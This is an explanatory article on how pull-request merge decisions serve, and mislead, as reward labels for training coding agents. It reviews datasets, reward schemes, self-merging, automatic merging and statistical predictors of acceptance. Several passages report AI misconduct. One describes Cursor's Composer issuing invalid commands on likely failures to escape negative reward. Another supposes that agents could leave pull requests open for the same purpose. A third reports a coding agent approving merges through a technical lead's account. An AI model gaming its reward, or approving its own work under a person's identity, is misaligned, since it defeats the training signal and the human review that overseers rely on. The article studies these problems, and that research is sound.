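# What a Pull Request Merge Decision Encodes as a Reward Label for Coding Agents

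## What does a merge record, and how does it become a reward?

A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a software project's code. Its author submits it to the project's maintainers, who decide what enters the code. They can merge it (add it to the main code), close it, or leave it open. GitHub, the largest host of software projects, has kept a public record of these decisions for more than a decade. Many of the newer decisions are on pull requests from coding agents, which are AI systems that read a project's files, edit them, run commands and submit the result, with a person supplying little more than the task.

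Anyone training a coding agent needs a way to score its work, and the maintainer's decision is an obvious candidate. It costs the trainer nothing and comes from someone who has to maintain the code. But maintainers often don't give a reason. A merge may mean that the code was correct, that it suited the project, or that a busy reviewer trusted the submitter. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 11,048 closed pull requests from agents and concluded that outcomes alone are unreliable indicators of how well an agent performs.

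### From issue to outcome

A typical case starts with a bug report, which GitHub calls an issue. *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user reports that a function crashes when it receives a single sequence instead of a batch. Suppose a maintainer assigns that issue to Copilot, GitHub's own coding agent. According to GitHub's documentation, assigning an issue to Copilot always creates a pull request. Copilot makes a branch (a separate line of the code to work on), opens a draft pull request, and adds its edits in batches called commits. When it has finished, it requests a review, as Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot coding agent tasks* describes.

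Next, continuous integration (CI) runs automatic builds and tests on the proposed change. For Copilot's pull requests, CI doesn't start until a person clicks a button to allow it, and the developer who gave Copilot the task cannot approve the resulting pull request, according to Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks*. A reviewer who wants changes can leave a comment, which sets the agent working again. The reviewer can also push commits to the same branch, according to GitHub, so the merged code may be partly the reviewer's. The process ends when somebody merges the pull request or closes it unmerged, but some pull requests stay open.

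In Zhu and colleagues' example, a human developer wrote the patch, and a maintainer commented that it was verified and merged it. The patch does not fix the bug. It changes how the function reads the dimensions of its input, but a later line still expects two dimensions where the input has one, so the crash moves to that line. The example may be made up, since the repository's name is a placeholder, but a real pull request like it would still be recorded as a merge, the same as a good fix.

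### The merge label

For training, the whole history shrinks to one number per pull request, the merge label *y*:

- *y* = 1 if somebody merged it
- *y* = 0 if somebody closed it unmerged
- no value while it stays open

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) computes the merge rate in the usual way, as merged pull requests divided by merged plus closed ones. In its sample, 475 of 567 agent pull requests (84%) and 516 of 567 human pull requests (91%) were merged.

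Leaving out open pull requests can noticeably raise the merge rate. Over ten months, the .NET team at Microsoft received 878 pull requests from Copilot in one of its main repositories and merged 535, or 61%. A summary of the team's account by daily.dev, a news site for developers, gives a success rate of 67.9%, which implies a denominator of about 788. Presumably the other 90 or so were still undecided.

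A trainer can drop pull requests that are still open, wait for a decision, or set a deadline and count silence as a refusal. Dropping them is harmless if they resemble the decided ones, but if difficult changes stay open longer, the labelled set will contain too many easy changes. A deadline keeps the open pull requests in the set, but it can label one as refused simply because the maintainer was on holiday.

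### Three routes into training

Reinforcement learning trains a model using scores. The model produces several outputs for the same task, a scoring rule (the reward) gives each one a number, and the trainer adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Over thousands of tasks, the model shifts toward whatever raises the score, whether or not the score's designer intended it.

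Trainers can use merge decisions in three ways. They can use them as a filter, keeping only merged changes for the model to imitate. They can treat a merged change as a reference answer and score the agent's patch by its similarity to that change. Or they can use the decision on the agent's own pull request as the reward, either directly or through a reward model trained to predict that decision. Only the third method involves anyone judging the agent's own work, because the first two reuse decisions about code that someone else wrote.

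### Merged changes as examples

The paper by Zhu and colleagues is the most thorough recent case of filtering. They collected 16.4 million pull requests from 274,000 repositories. About 38% changed no core source files, 25% looked like the work of bots, and 24.5% lacked a merge or an approval (a pull request could fail on several counts). Removing these left 3.05 million. They then removed changes to more than five core files, applied length limits, and took at most 2,000 pull requests from any one repository, ending with 2.0 million. According to their appendix, they accepted any pull request with the status merged *or* approved, so the dataset could include changes that a reviewer approved but nobody merged.

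They rewrote each remaining change as a set of search-and-replace edits, checked that the edits reproduced the finished code exactly, and added the text of the linked issue if there was one. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model, on this corpus and then fine-tuned it on the steps of fixing a bug. They tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues where success means passing the project's tests. The model solved 30.6% of the issues when it was trained on the pull requests first, compared with 17.6% with fine-tuning alone.

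The results don't show that the merge filter produced those 13 points. Zhu and colleagues also trained the model on pull requests prepared by an older recipe, and it reached 20.4%. That recipe also discards pull requests that nobody approved or merged, so something else must explain the ten-point gap between the two. Their tests on the Python portion of the data explain part of it. Going back to the usual line-numbered patch format lowered the score by 3.4 points, and leaving out the linked issues lowered it by 2.1. None of these comparisons puts the four million unmerged pull requests back in. The paper is therefore good evidence that training on pull requests teaches a model to edit code, but little evidence about whether the maintainers' verdicts helped.

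A filter also discards every change with *y* = 0, so training gives the model no direct information about what separates a merged change from a refused one.

### Merged changes as the reference answer

Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, used merged changes inside reinforcement learning. The team, mostly at Meta, gathered 24 million merged pull requests and filtered them to about 11 million. From these they picked bug fixes with a linked issue. The model received the issue and the full text of the relevant files, some of which needed no change, and had to write a patch. The reward was

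R = −1 if the output had the wrong format, and otherwise similarity(model's patch, merged patch), a number from 0 to 1.

A standard Python routine for comparing sequences computes the similarity, and the code is never run. The routine's basic measure is 2*M*/*T*, where *M* is the number of matching characters and *T* is the total length of both texts.

The model wrote 16 attempts for each problem. The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), gives attempt *i* an advantage equal to its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Attempts above the average become more likely. If all 16 get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that problem. This helps explain the result of one of the paper's side experiments, in which Wei and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for an exact match with the merged patch and 0 for anything else. Exact matches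 were very rare, the average reward stayed near zero, and the model improved less than it did with partial credit.

The resulting 70-billion-parameter model solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified, a strong result for its size in early 2025. To get that score, it generated 500 patches per problem and used tests to choose among them. In a simpler comparison, each model got the right files and one attempt. The original Llama model solved 5.4%, largely because it rarely got the format right. A version trained by imitation solved 29.6%, and the reinforcement-learning version solved 34.8%. The similarity reward therefore added about five points over imitation, much less than the comparison with the original model suggests.

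This reward can score a wrong patch higher than a correct one. If a merged patch of 150 characters contains "<=" and an attempt is identical except for "<", the attempt scores 298/299, or 0.997, even though it may well be wrong. A correct fix in a different style could score far lower. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may keep the model from exploring solutions that work equally well but look different.

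Later work partly supports this. In *Satori-SWE* (2025), training on string matching reduced syntax errors but did not improve the model's reasoning, while using a learned reward model gave better results overall but more syntax errors. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) kept the merged patch as the reference but had a language model judge whether the generated patch meant the same thing. This worked better than comparing text, which was unreliable when the similarity fell below 0.5.

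The more common reward comes from running the project's tests on the agent's patch, regardless of how closely it resembles the merged patch. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends tests as the main reward for fixing issues when tests are available, with similarity as an auxiliary signal. Wei and colleagues avoided tests because running real projects takes a lot of resources and many projects lack a working environment to run in.

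Test-based rewards still depend on merge decisions. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) describes a pipeline that takes a merged pull request, splits it into the fix and the accompanying tests, and checks that the tests fail before the fix and pass after it. A maintainer's decision to merge therefore selected both the task and the tests, even though the agent can earn full reward with a patch that looks nothing like the original. The team also warns that the written instruction may leave out project conventions or maintainers' expectations, so a patch can pass the tests and still miss what the maintainers wanted.

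### The agent's own merges as the reward

In the simplest and most direct scheme, the agent submits a pull request, someone decides whether to merge it, and the reward is *y*. But merge decisions are too scarce for training at scale. Wei and colleagues scored 512 attempts at each of 1,600 training steps, over 800,000 in all. The .NET team's ten months of decisions would cover about one and a half of those steps. GRPO also needs 16 attempts at the same issue, and no maintainer will review 16 pull requests for one bug.

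Researchers are therefore interested in learned reward models, which can score any number of attempts once trained on enough real decisions. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, built one from people's use of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. They split 38,241 conversations into 151,837 segments, each running from a user's request to the agent's report that it is done. Only 6% of the segments had a merge label.

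Every segment that contributed to a pull request also inherits the same *y*, even if later work overwrote it, and users sometimes revert the agent's edits or push their own fixes before merging. Wang and colleagues therefore define a second measure, code survival, which is the share of the lines a segment added or modified that remains in the final merged change. If an agent writes 100 lines and a reviewer replaces 80 of them before merging, the merge label is 1 and code survival is 0.2. The researchers say their model can be used for reinforcement learning, but the uses they report are ranking attempts, stopping bad runs early and choosing training examples.

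The large laboratories' practices are much harder to establish. The best-known statement is in OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025), which announced a coding agent running on a model named codex-1. OpenAI says it used reinforcement learning on real-world tasks to train codex-1 to write code that "closely mirrors human style and PR preferences" and to run tests repeatedly until they pass. The safety document that OpenAI (2025) published the same day repeats the sentence and adds no detail about the reward. OpenAI does not explain in either document how it measured the preferences. They could have come from real merge decisions, from paid programmers comparing patches, or from a model applying written criteria. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) lists creating pull requests among the tasks that a later model trained on, but does not explain how OpenAI scored the model's attempts.

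xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1* (2025) is vaguer still. It mentions training data that "reflect real-world pull requests" and ratings by experienced developers, and is silent on whether merge outcomes served as labels or rewards.

Two companies have published more, and both describe feedback that arrives sooner than a merge. The Qwen Team trained on conversations between senior engineers at its company and a coding assistant, using another model to label each engineer's reply as positive, neutral or negative. Excluding the opening requests, 20.0% of the replies were negative and 3.5% were positive. The team chose not to train a reward model on this feedback, reasoning that a model in training tends to exploit the gap between what a reward model scores highly and what users want.

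The code-editor company Cursor comes closest to rewarding an agent for what happens to its own work. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor turns users' responses into rewards for its Composer model and can release a new version as often as every five hours. They do not mention merges, but one of their measures of success is whether the agent's edits persist in the codebase, which is similar to code survival.

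Jackson and colleagues also report that Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model had issued an invalid command. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, since a discarded example could never bring a negative reward. They fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. A trainer who rewards merges and discards pull requests that are still open would have a similar problem, because an agent could avoid a reward of zero by submitting changes that nobody gets round to closing.

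## Does a merge mean that a second person judged the code?

A pull request can be merged without a second person judging the code. GitHub records which account merged it and when, but the merge label leaves out even the account. The label is 1 whether a maintainer read every line of someone else's code and accepted it, the operator (the person who gave the agent its task) glanced at the result and clicked the button, or a script merged the change because the tests passed. A trainer who rewards merges probably has the first case in mind.

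### Who merges agents' pull requests?

*Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) compared 33,596 pull requests from five coding agents with 6,618 from human developers. Both sets came from AIDev, a public collection of 932,791 agent pull requests with a smaller human sample. AIDev had no comments, reviews or commits for the human pull requests, so the team fetched them from GitHub. The same account submitted and merged 77.51% of the merged agent pull requests and 57.63% of the merged human ones.

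The team wanted to know what distinguishes merged pull requests from the rest. They described each pull request with 64 features in six families and fitted logistic regressions, which model the log-odds of a merge as a weighted sum of the features. They fitted one model to the human pull requests, one to all the agent pull requests, and one to each agent's pull requests. To see how much a family mattered, they removed it and measured how much worse the model fitted. The table shows this drop in fit as a share of the full model's explanatory power. The shares don't add up to 100% because the families overlap.

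| Feature family | Features | Human | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitter attributes | 6 | 69.0% | 76.2% |
| Reviews and discussion | 26 | 7.1% | 4.7% |
| Repository attributes | 3 | 6.6% | 2.5% |
| Change size and commits | 18 | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Description | 8 | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Linked issues and context | 3 | 0.1% | 1.0% |

The submitter family includes follower counts, past reviews, and same_user, which is 1 when the submitter also integrates the change. A same_user value of 1 multiplied the odds of a merge by about 219 for human pull requests and by 5,419 for agent ones.

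Odds ratios that large are suspicious. An unmerged pull request has no integrator, and Yoshioka and colleagues don't explain how they filled in same_user for those cases. If they entered 0, the feature can be 1 only for merged pull requests, so the model is partly predicting the merge from the merge itself. If they used the account that closed the pull request, the problem is milder, but the feature still isn't known until the decision is made. Either way, the table is weak evidence that maintainers care mostly about who submits a change.

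The results for individual agents support this. The usual measure of such a model is its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random merged pull request above a random unmerged one, where 0.5 is guessing. The AUC was 0.997 for OpenAI's Codex, 0.810 for Cognition's Devin and 0.775 for Copilot. According to *OpenAI Codex Review*, a field report by the software vendor Engine Labs, Codex committed its work under the user's own GitHub account. The submitter and integrator could therefore easily match. Copilot and Devin have bot accounts, which rarely merge anything. The most important feature families were change size and commits for Copilot, and reviews for Devin.

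The 77.51% self-merge rate also depends on the account type. *On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) reports that bot accounts opened 4,751 of what appear to be the same 24,014 merged agent pull requests, and human accounts opened the other 19,263. Yoshioka and colleagues' percentage corresponds to about 18,600 self-merges. If bots almost never merge their own pull requests, nearly all of those self-merges came from human accounts, so **when an agent worked through a person's account, the same account merged the result about 97% of the time**.

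Bot accounts almost never merge their own pull requests, but this doesn't show that someone independent made the decision. The person who assigned the task to Copilot might also merge its pull request. GitHub bars that person from approving it, but the project might not require an approval before merging.

### Merges without visible discussion

A self-merged pull request may still have been reviewed, since a colleague can approve a change and leave the author to merge it. Gao and colleagues therefore counted the pull requests that received no comment or review from anyone except their author and AI bots. These made up 19.8% of merged human pull requests and 79.0% of merged agent pull requests from human accounts. They suspect that agents were given the easier tasks, but didn't test this.

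For bot accounts the figure was under 2%, but this doesn't establish close scrutiny, because the measure treats the bot as the author and counts its operator's own comments as outside feedback. By this measure, an operator who asks Copilot to fix a typo has reviewed the pull request, but a Codex operator who asks for the same fix in OpenAI's interface has not, because GitHub has no record of the request.

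Some reviewers are also AI systems. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compared agent and human pull requests within the same projects. About 71% of the agent pull requests had a recorded review. Of those, 58% had only AI reviewers, 34% had both AI and human reviewers, and 8% had only human reviewers, so a human reviewed about 30% of all the agent pull requests. Around a quarter of the human comments on agent pull requests were instructions to the agent, compared with under 2% on human pull requests. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) uses the term "closed-loop review" for cases where AI both writes and reviews the code, but notes that people may have taken part as well.

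Yoshioka and colleagues found that each additional reviewer comment was associated with 2.7% higher odds of a merge for human pull requests and 2.8% lower odds for agent ones. They suggest that a long discussion of an agent's change may reflect how much correction it needs. A merge with no comments could then mean either that the change was good or that nobody looked at it.

An approval doesn't show that a second person judged the code. At the web-hosting company Vercel, people approved over half of the pull requests in one repository without a comment and rubber-stamped 18% in under five minutes, according to Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (Chung and Hassan, 2026) notes that a 30-second approval and a thorough review look identical in GitHub's event log. The approval may not come from a person at all. *Who Approved This?*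 (Manji, 2026) reports that 71 of 263 merges at a fintech startup had only approvals that a coding agent had submitted through the technical lead's account.

A lack of comments is also only weak evidence that nobody judged the code, because maintainers can read code carefully without writing anything. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* found no feedback loop in 79.1% of the merged agent pull requests it inspected, but maintainers may still have read that code carefully.

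### Automatic merging

In an automatic merge, software merges a change once it meets conditions that someone set in advance. These conditions can differ within one project. Frostyard's *auto merger* merges updates from Dependabot, a bot that upgrades libraries, as soon as all CI checks pass. It merges documentation changes if they modify only permitted files and pass any checks that run. A change that addresses an issue also needs a comment saying "LGTM" (looks good to me) posted after the latest commit. All three kinds of change get the label y = 1 when merged, but only the last requires a verdict on the particular change.

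*LGTM! Characteristics of Auto-Merged LLM-based Agentic PRs* (Branco, Canelas and colleagues, 2026) examined automatic merges in AIDev. Projects tended to auto-merge either all of their agent pull requests or none, and more mature projects tended to auto-merge none. The auto-merged changes were smaller and more focused, and maintainers were more cautious about deletions. Codex and Claude Code had the highest auto-merge rates, and maintainers auto-merged agents' work more often than people's. In a project that auto-merges everything that passes its checks, the merge label adds almost no information beyond the test result.

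These merges are hard to count from the public record. Chung and Hassan reconstructed the histories of 29,585 agent pull requests, mostly from mid-2025, and found only 54 that a bot account had merged. In 33 of them, a person had reviewed the change first and the bot just carried out the merge. The other 21 had no recorded review, though a person might still have set the rule for merging them. The actual number of automatic merges is probably far higher than 54, because GitHub can attribute an automatic merge to the person who turned the feature on. At Manji's startup, an agent had set up 24 automatic merges that were recorded under the lead's account.

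Skipping human review may lose little information when the changes are easy. In an experiment, Vercel let 671 pull requests that a classifier had marked low-risk merge without a human reviewer. It reverted none of them, compared with 2 of 513 low-risk changes that people reviewed. The only rollback that involved an incident came from a change that the classifier had marked high-risk and a person had approved. These numbers are too small to support broad conclusions about human review, but they do suggest that a person's approval of an easy change adds little information beyond an automatic merge. Meta also merges some changes automatically.

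### When does the pull request open?

Only patches that become pull requests get a merge label, so screening patches beforehand can change the merge rate. Suppose two agents each write 100 patches, and maintainers would accept 60 of each agent's patches. The first agent opens a pull request for every patch, and its merge rate is 60%. The second agent's operators review the patches first and discard 30 of the 40 that maintainers would reject. They open 70 pull requests, maintainers merge 60, and the merge rate is 86%. The agents are equally good, but the first produces 40 labels of 0 and the second produces 10.

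Codex and Copilot differed in roughly this way in 2025. When OpenAI launched Codex in May, it said that Codex finishes its work in a private environment and that the user can then review it, ask for revisions, open a pull request or copy the changes into a local project. Users could therefore discard bad work before anyone on GitHub saw it, and a good patch that they copied locally might never receive a label of 1. Copilot opened a draft pull request when it received the task, so an abandoned attempt could leave a closed pull request and a label of 0. A Copilot task that somebody cancels early has few commits, which may partly explain why, in Yoshioka and colleagues' model, each additional commit roughly doubled the odds of a merge for Copilot but slightly lowered them for Devin.

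The evidence on Devin is less direct. Chung and Hassan found that an agent account made the first commit in at least 96% of Devin's pull requests, as it did for Copilot, so Devin was putting its own work on GitHub. In a chart on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, Devin's success rate was around 65% whether or not drafts were included. Neither source shows how often Devin's users inspected the code before the pull request opened.

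Chung and Hassan classify at least 95.6% of the pull requests from OpenAI's Codex as started by humans, again based on the first commit. Codex commits under the user's account, so the figure may reflect whose account was used more than who did the work. They also report that 90.3% of Copilot's pull requests entered a review phase, while 76.5% of OpenAI's went straight to an outcome. But a review request alone puts a pull request in that phase, and Copilot sends one automatically.

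Raw merge rates therefore can't be used to rank agents. In AIDev, *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that projects had merged 82.59% of Codex's pull requests and 43.04% of Copilot's. On Logicstar's *Agents in the Wild*, a dashboard with broader coverage of public GitHub, the rates are 93.38% and 77.44%. Part of the difference arises because Logicstar's rates leave out open pull requests. With those included, its counts give 87% and 62%, still a much narrower gap than in AIDev. Logicstar warns against using the rates to judge quality, because Copilot opens drafts without prior approval, while Codex waits for a human.

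The mix of projects also affects merge rates. In *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026), pull requests from undisclosed agents had a merge rate 8.5 points above the human rate overall, but 4.0 points below it within the same repositories. Statistical adjustment can account for such differences. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) adjusts for the repository and how far along it was in its history of agent pull requests, and estimates merge probabilities of 84.3% for Claude, 73.5% for Codex and 43% for Devin. It can't adjust for patches that users discarded in private, because those patches left no record.

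### Recording errors

Even when a maintainer did judge the code, the label can be wrong. Researchers usually take it from merged_at, a field GitHub fills in when it detects a merge. GitHub also fills it in when a maintainer uses its squash button, which combines several commits into one. But if the maintainer squashes the commits by hand or cherry-picks them (copies selected commits onto the main branch), the copies have new identifiers, and GitHub may not connect them to the pull request. The maintainer then closes the pull request, merged_at stays empty, and the accepted work is labelled 0.

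*The Promises and Perils of Mining GitHub* (Kalliamvakou, Gousios and colleagues, 2014) listed this problem among the hazards of research on GitHub data. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, appears to be affected because a bot adds the approved change to the main branch and then closes the pull request. If so, a trainer who relied on merged_at would label most of PyTorch's accepted work as refused. Searching the main branch for commits that mention the pull request's number would recover some of these cases.

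The opposite error happens with stacked pull requests, where each change builds on the previous one's branch. Manji counted nine merges into working branches of this kind. GitHub records each of these pull requests as merged, although that merge alone doesn't put the code into the main branch.

Researchers also introduce errors when they collect and label the data. Yoshioka and colleagues counted every pull request without a merge date as not merged, including the open ones. Comparing their totals with Gao and colleagues' counts of closed pull requests suggests that about 1,235 of the 9,582 "unmerged" agent pull requests, or 13%, were still open. Chung and Hassan had to drop 2,107 of Copilot's 4,971 pull requests because their data contained no closing event. For 1,334 of these, data collection had stopped at 30 events, so the study disproportionately lost pull requests with long histories,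 where people were most likely to have discussed the code.

| Event | Recorded label | What the label shows |
|---|---|---|
| Another person reviews the change and merges it | 1 | An independent person accepted it |
| The operator merges the agent's work | 1 | The operator accepted it, perhaps without reading it |
| Software merges the change once checks pass | 1 | The change met conditions set in advance |
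| Someone merges it with no visible discussion | 1 | Acceptance, with the depth of review unknown |
| Someone merges it into another working branch | 1 | It entered that branch, but perhaps not the main code |
| The operator discards the patch before a pull request exists | None | Nothing, and the agent's merge rate looks better |
| The operator closes a draft that the agent opened at once | 0 | This attempt didn't go ahead |
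| A maintainer or bot copies the change into the main code and closes the pull request | 0 | A recording error, since the project accepted the work |
| The pull request stays open | None, or 0 in some studies | No decision yet |

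## What predicts whether a pull request is accepted?

Maintainers rarely give their reasons, so researchers, including Yoshioka and colleagues, fit statistical models to find the traits that accepted pull requests share. Most of this work predates coding agents. It is good evidence of what usually accompanies a merge, but much weaker evidence of why maintainers merge.

### Few technical rejections

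Gousios, Pinzger and van Deursen (2014), in *An Exploratory Study of the Pull-based Software Development Model*, studied 166,884 pull requests to 291 GitHub projects, about 85% of which were merged. They trained a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on the outcome, on 15 features of each pull request. Three features predicted the decision about as well as all 15: the number of recent commits to the same files, the amount of code in the project, and the number of files changed. The number of recent commits mattered most by a wide margin, and changes to code under active development were very likely to be merged. Including tests made no visible difference, since maintainers merged 83% of the pull requests that touched test code, close to the overall rate.

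The forest's AUC was 0.94, but only 86% of its predictions were right, and predicting a merge every time would have been right about 85% of the time. The team also split the data at random, so pull requests from the same project landed in both the training set and the test set. A project's line count nearly identifies the project, so the forest may have partly learned which projects merge almost everything.

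The more useful result for a trainer comes from 350 unmerged pull requests that the researchers read by hand.

| Why the pull request was closed | Share |
|---|---|
| Other work overtook it: a better pull request replaced it (18%), it clashed with work under way (5%), or the project had moved on (4%) | 27% |
| The project didn't want it, or not yet: deferred (8%), unnecessary (6%), already present (2%) | 16% |
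| It broke the project's submission rules (9%) or its tests failed to run (1%) | 10% |
| The implementation was incorrect, missing or against project standards | 13% |
| It had in fact been merged | 19% |
| The readers couldn't tell | 15% |

Excluding the last two rows, faulty implementation accounts for about a fifth of the rejections, and that category includes code that only broke project standards. More of the 350 pull requests had actually been merged than had been rejected for faulty implementation, even though Gousios and colleagues had already searched commits and comments for merges that GitHub missed. Most of the 350 would be mislabeled if used as examples of bad code.

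### The largest synthesis

In *Pull Request Decisions Explained*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues reviewed the literature and found 94 features that earlier papers had linked to merge decisions. They added one more, whether the same account submitted and integrated the pull request. Their data cover 3,347,937 closed pull requests from 11,230 GitHub projects, up to mid-2019.

They report their results as odds ratios. If *p* is the probability of a merge, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), so a merge rate of 80% gives odds of 4. An odds ratio divides the odds in one situation by the odds in another. Logistic regression estimates a ratio for every feature at once:

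log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Raising *x*₁ by one unit, with the other features unchanged, multiplies the odds of a merge by *e* to the power *b*₁, which is called the odds ratio for *x*₁. A ratio above 1 means that a higher *x*₁ is associated with higher odds of a merge, and a ratio below 1 means that it is associated with lower odds.

Odds ratios can make a modest difference look large. Among the pull requests without comments, 93.3% were merged when someone other than the submitter made the decision, and 88.3% when the submitter did. The merge rate is only five points lower in the second case, but the odds fall from 13.9 to 7.5, a ratio of 0.54. Dey and Mockus (2020) warn in *Effect of Technical and Social Factors on Pull Request Quality* that odds ratios overstate effects in this way when the outcome is common, as merges are.

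The main model of Zhang and colleagues has 46 features and gives each project its own baseline. These are the seven strongest.

| Feature | Odds ratio | Share of explained variation |
|---|---|---|
| The submitter also merged or closed it | 0.52 | 31.2% |
| It stayed open longer | 0.61 | 21.1% |
| The integrator had reviewed more in the project | 1.53 | 13.5% |
| It had comments | 0.63 | 12.0% |
| The submitter was a core member | 1.29 | 5.3% |
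| It had more commits | 1.30 | 4.5% |
| Someone besides the submitter and the core team commented | 1.21 | 3.8% |

Each odds ratio is for an increase of one standard deviation, after log-transforming counts and times. The last column shows each feature's share of the variation that the model explains, so the top five features account for 83% of that variation, not 83% of decisions. The AUC was 0.82 on the most recent tenth of the data, which the team held out for testing. The odds ratio was 1.00 for the number of changed lines and 1.02 for the presence of tests, and each feature accounted for at most 0.01% of the explained variation.

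The top row seems to contradict Yoshioka and colleagues, who found that a self-merge multiplied the odds of acceptance for human pull requests by about 219. Different definitions probably explain this. Zhang and colleagues count whoever closes a pull request as its integrator, so a developer who withdraws their own pull request counts as its integrator, and the outcome is recorded as 0 (not merged).

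### How context changes the predictors

Zhang and colleagues refitted the model to different parts of the data, and the ranking changed considerably. When submitters decided on their own pull requests, their review experience made up 31% of the explained variation, but the integrator's experience made up none when someone else decided. This is probably because outsiders can close their own pull requests but can't merge them, so review experience partly reflects who has the right to merge. Core membership's share also fell from 9% to 1% when someone else decided, while the share for time open rose from 19% to 44% and the share for the presence of comments from 10% to 27%.

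The importance of some predictors also depends on whether a project uses continuous integration (CI). In projects with CI, the share of failed builds accounted for 18% of the explained variation, with an odds ratio of 0.65. Of the strong predictors, this one comes closest to measuring whether the code works. The presence of comments accounted for 25% of the explained variation in projects without CI and 10% in projects with it, perhaps because submitters can learn from the builds what they would otherwise learn from a reviewer.

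The number of commits accounted for 11% of the explained variation in merge decisions among pull requests with comments, and none among those without. A positive tone in the comments was also associated with merging, but it accounted for only about 3%. Self-integration accounted for 29% when there were comments and 42% when there were none.

The factors that predict acceptance also change over time. Recent activity in the same files was the dominant feature in Gousios and colleagues' data from 2012 and 2013. It still accounted for 7% of the explained variation before June 2016, but for none after June 2018. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because work spreads more widely across the code as projects mature. A model fitted to old merge decisions can therefore reproduce a preference that maintainers no longer show.

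### Effects that rise and then fall

Using an odds ratio means assuming that each extra unit of a feature changes the odds of acceptance in the same direction. Dey and Mockus tested this assumption on 470,925 closed pull requests to 3,349 popular packages from npm, the main JavaScript package registry. They trained a random forest and drew partial dependence plots, which show how the average prediction changes as one feature varies and the rest of the data stay the same.

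Many of the predictors had a nonlinear relationship with acceptance. The chance of acceptance peaked at around two commits, 20 added lines and four changed files, and then declined. Tiny changes were accepted less often than small ones, possibly because they contributed too little. The chance was high for pull requests with no comments on specific lines of code, much lower for those with one such comment, and then recovered gradually as the number of comments grew. For changed files, the team's logistic regression gave a small positive coefficient even though the curve falls beyond four files. About 80% of the pull requests changed fewer than four files, so the coefficient mostly reflects the rising part of the curve.

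Some relationships were nonlinear because the data mixed different kinds of submitter. Acceptance rose with experience until a submitter had contributed to about 5,000 projects, then fell. Most accounts beyond that point were bots, such as one that proposes library updates.

Dey and Mockus report an AUC of 0.94 for their random forest, which should be read with some caution. They also report a sensitivity of 0.69 and a specificity of 0.76. A model with those values can't have an AUC above about 0.93, so the three figures can't all describe the same test.

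Their strongest predictor in the regression was the share of earlier pull requests that the repository had accepted. The odds of acceptance were about 40% higher when that share was ten percentage points higher. In Zhang and colleagues' model, the same feature explains almost nothing, and all project features together explain 1% to 2%. But that model also includes a baseline for each project, which absorbs lasting differences between strict and lenient projects that the measured features could otherwise explain. The low figure is therefore poor evidence that the choice of project hardly matters.

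### Why a predictor is not a cause

In Dey and Mockus's regression, pull requests with more commits were less likely to be merged, but in Zhang and colleagues' model they were more likely to be. Zhang and colleagues then counted commits at submission and at closing, and found that more commits at submission went with fewer merges and more commits at closing went with more. A large submission is harder to accept, while commits added during review are often changes the reviewer asked for. An agent that split its work into extra commits would match the pattern at closing without giving the reviewer anything more.

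The time a pull request stays open has a similar problem. In Gousios and colleagues' data, merged pull requests stayed open for a median of 434 minutes and unmerged ones for 2,250. Maintainers may put off changes they already doubt, and merging a pull request closes it. Of the five strongest features in Zhang and colleagues' model, only core membership is known when the pull request arrives, which limits how useful such a model can be as a reward.

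A feature that looks like background information can reveal whether a pull request was accepted. Dey and Mockus excluded GitHub's field for the submitter's association with the project because they suspected that it is updated after the decision. Every submitter with an accepted contribution had some association on record, so a model could partly infer the outcome from that field.

Selection can also make acceptance appear to rise with experience. *On the impact of pull request decisions on future contributions* examined three large projects, including the automation tool Ansible, where 54.2% of contributors' first pull requests were accepted, compared with 80.0% of the first 50 from people who had sent at least 50. Practice may explain some of the difference. But contributors sent another pull request after 85.6% of acceptances and 73.0% of rejections, so those who reached 50 were disproportionately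 people whose early pull requests had been accepted.

### Do the findings hold for agents?

Most research on agents' pull requests, including much of the evidence on who merges them, uses the AIDev dataset. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes the full version, which covers 116,211 repositories and five agents: OpenAI's Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Collection stopped on 1 August 2025. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) describes an earlier release with 456,535 pull requests, about half the current total, so the numbers differ between papers.

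Only a curated subset has the comments, reviews and event histories that these questions need. Yoshioka and colleagues used this subset, which contains 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars (GitHub's bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity). *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) reports that the pull requests were opened between 24 December 2024 and 30 July 2025. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) counts 21,799 from Codex and only 459 from Claude Code. OpenAI released Codex in mid-May 2025, so about two-thirds of the subset comes from eleven weeks of one product's use. The tasks are more varied, with 14,450 new features, 8,106 fixes and 3,887 documentation changes, according to *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026).

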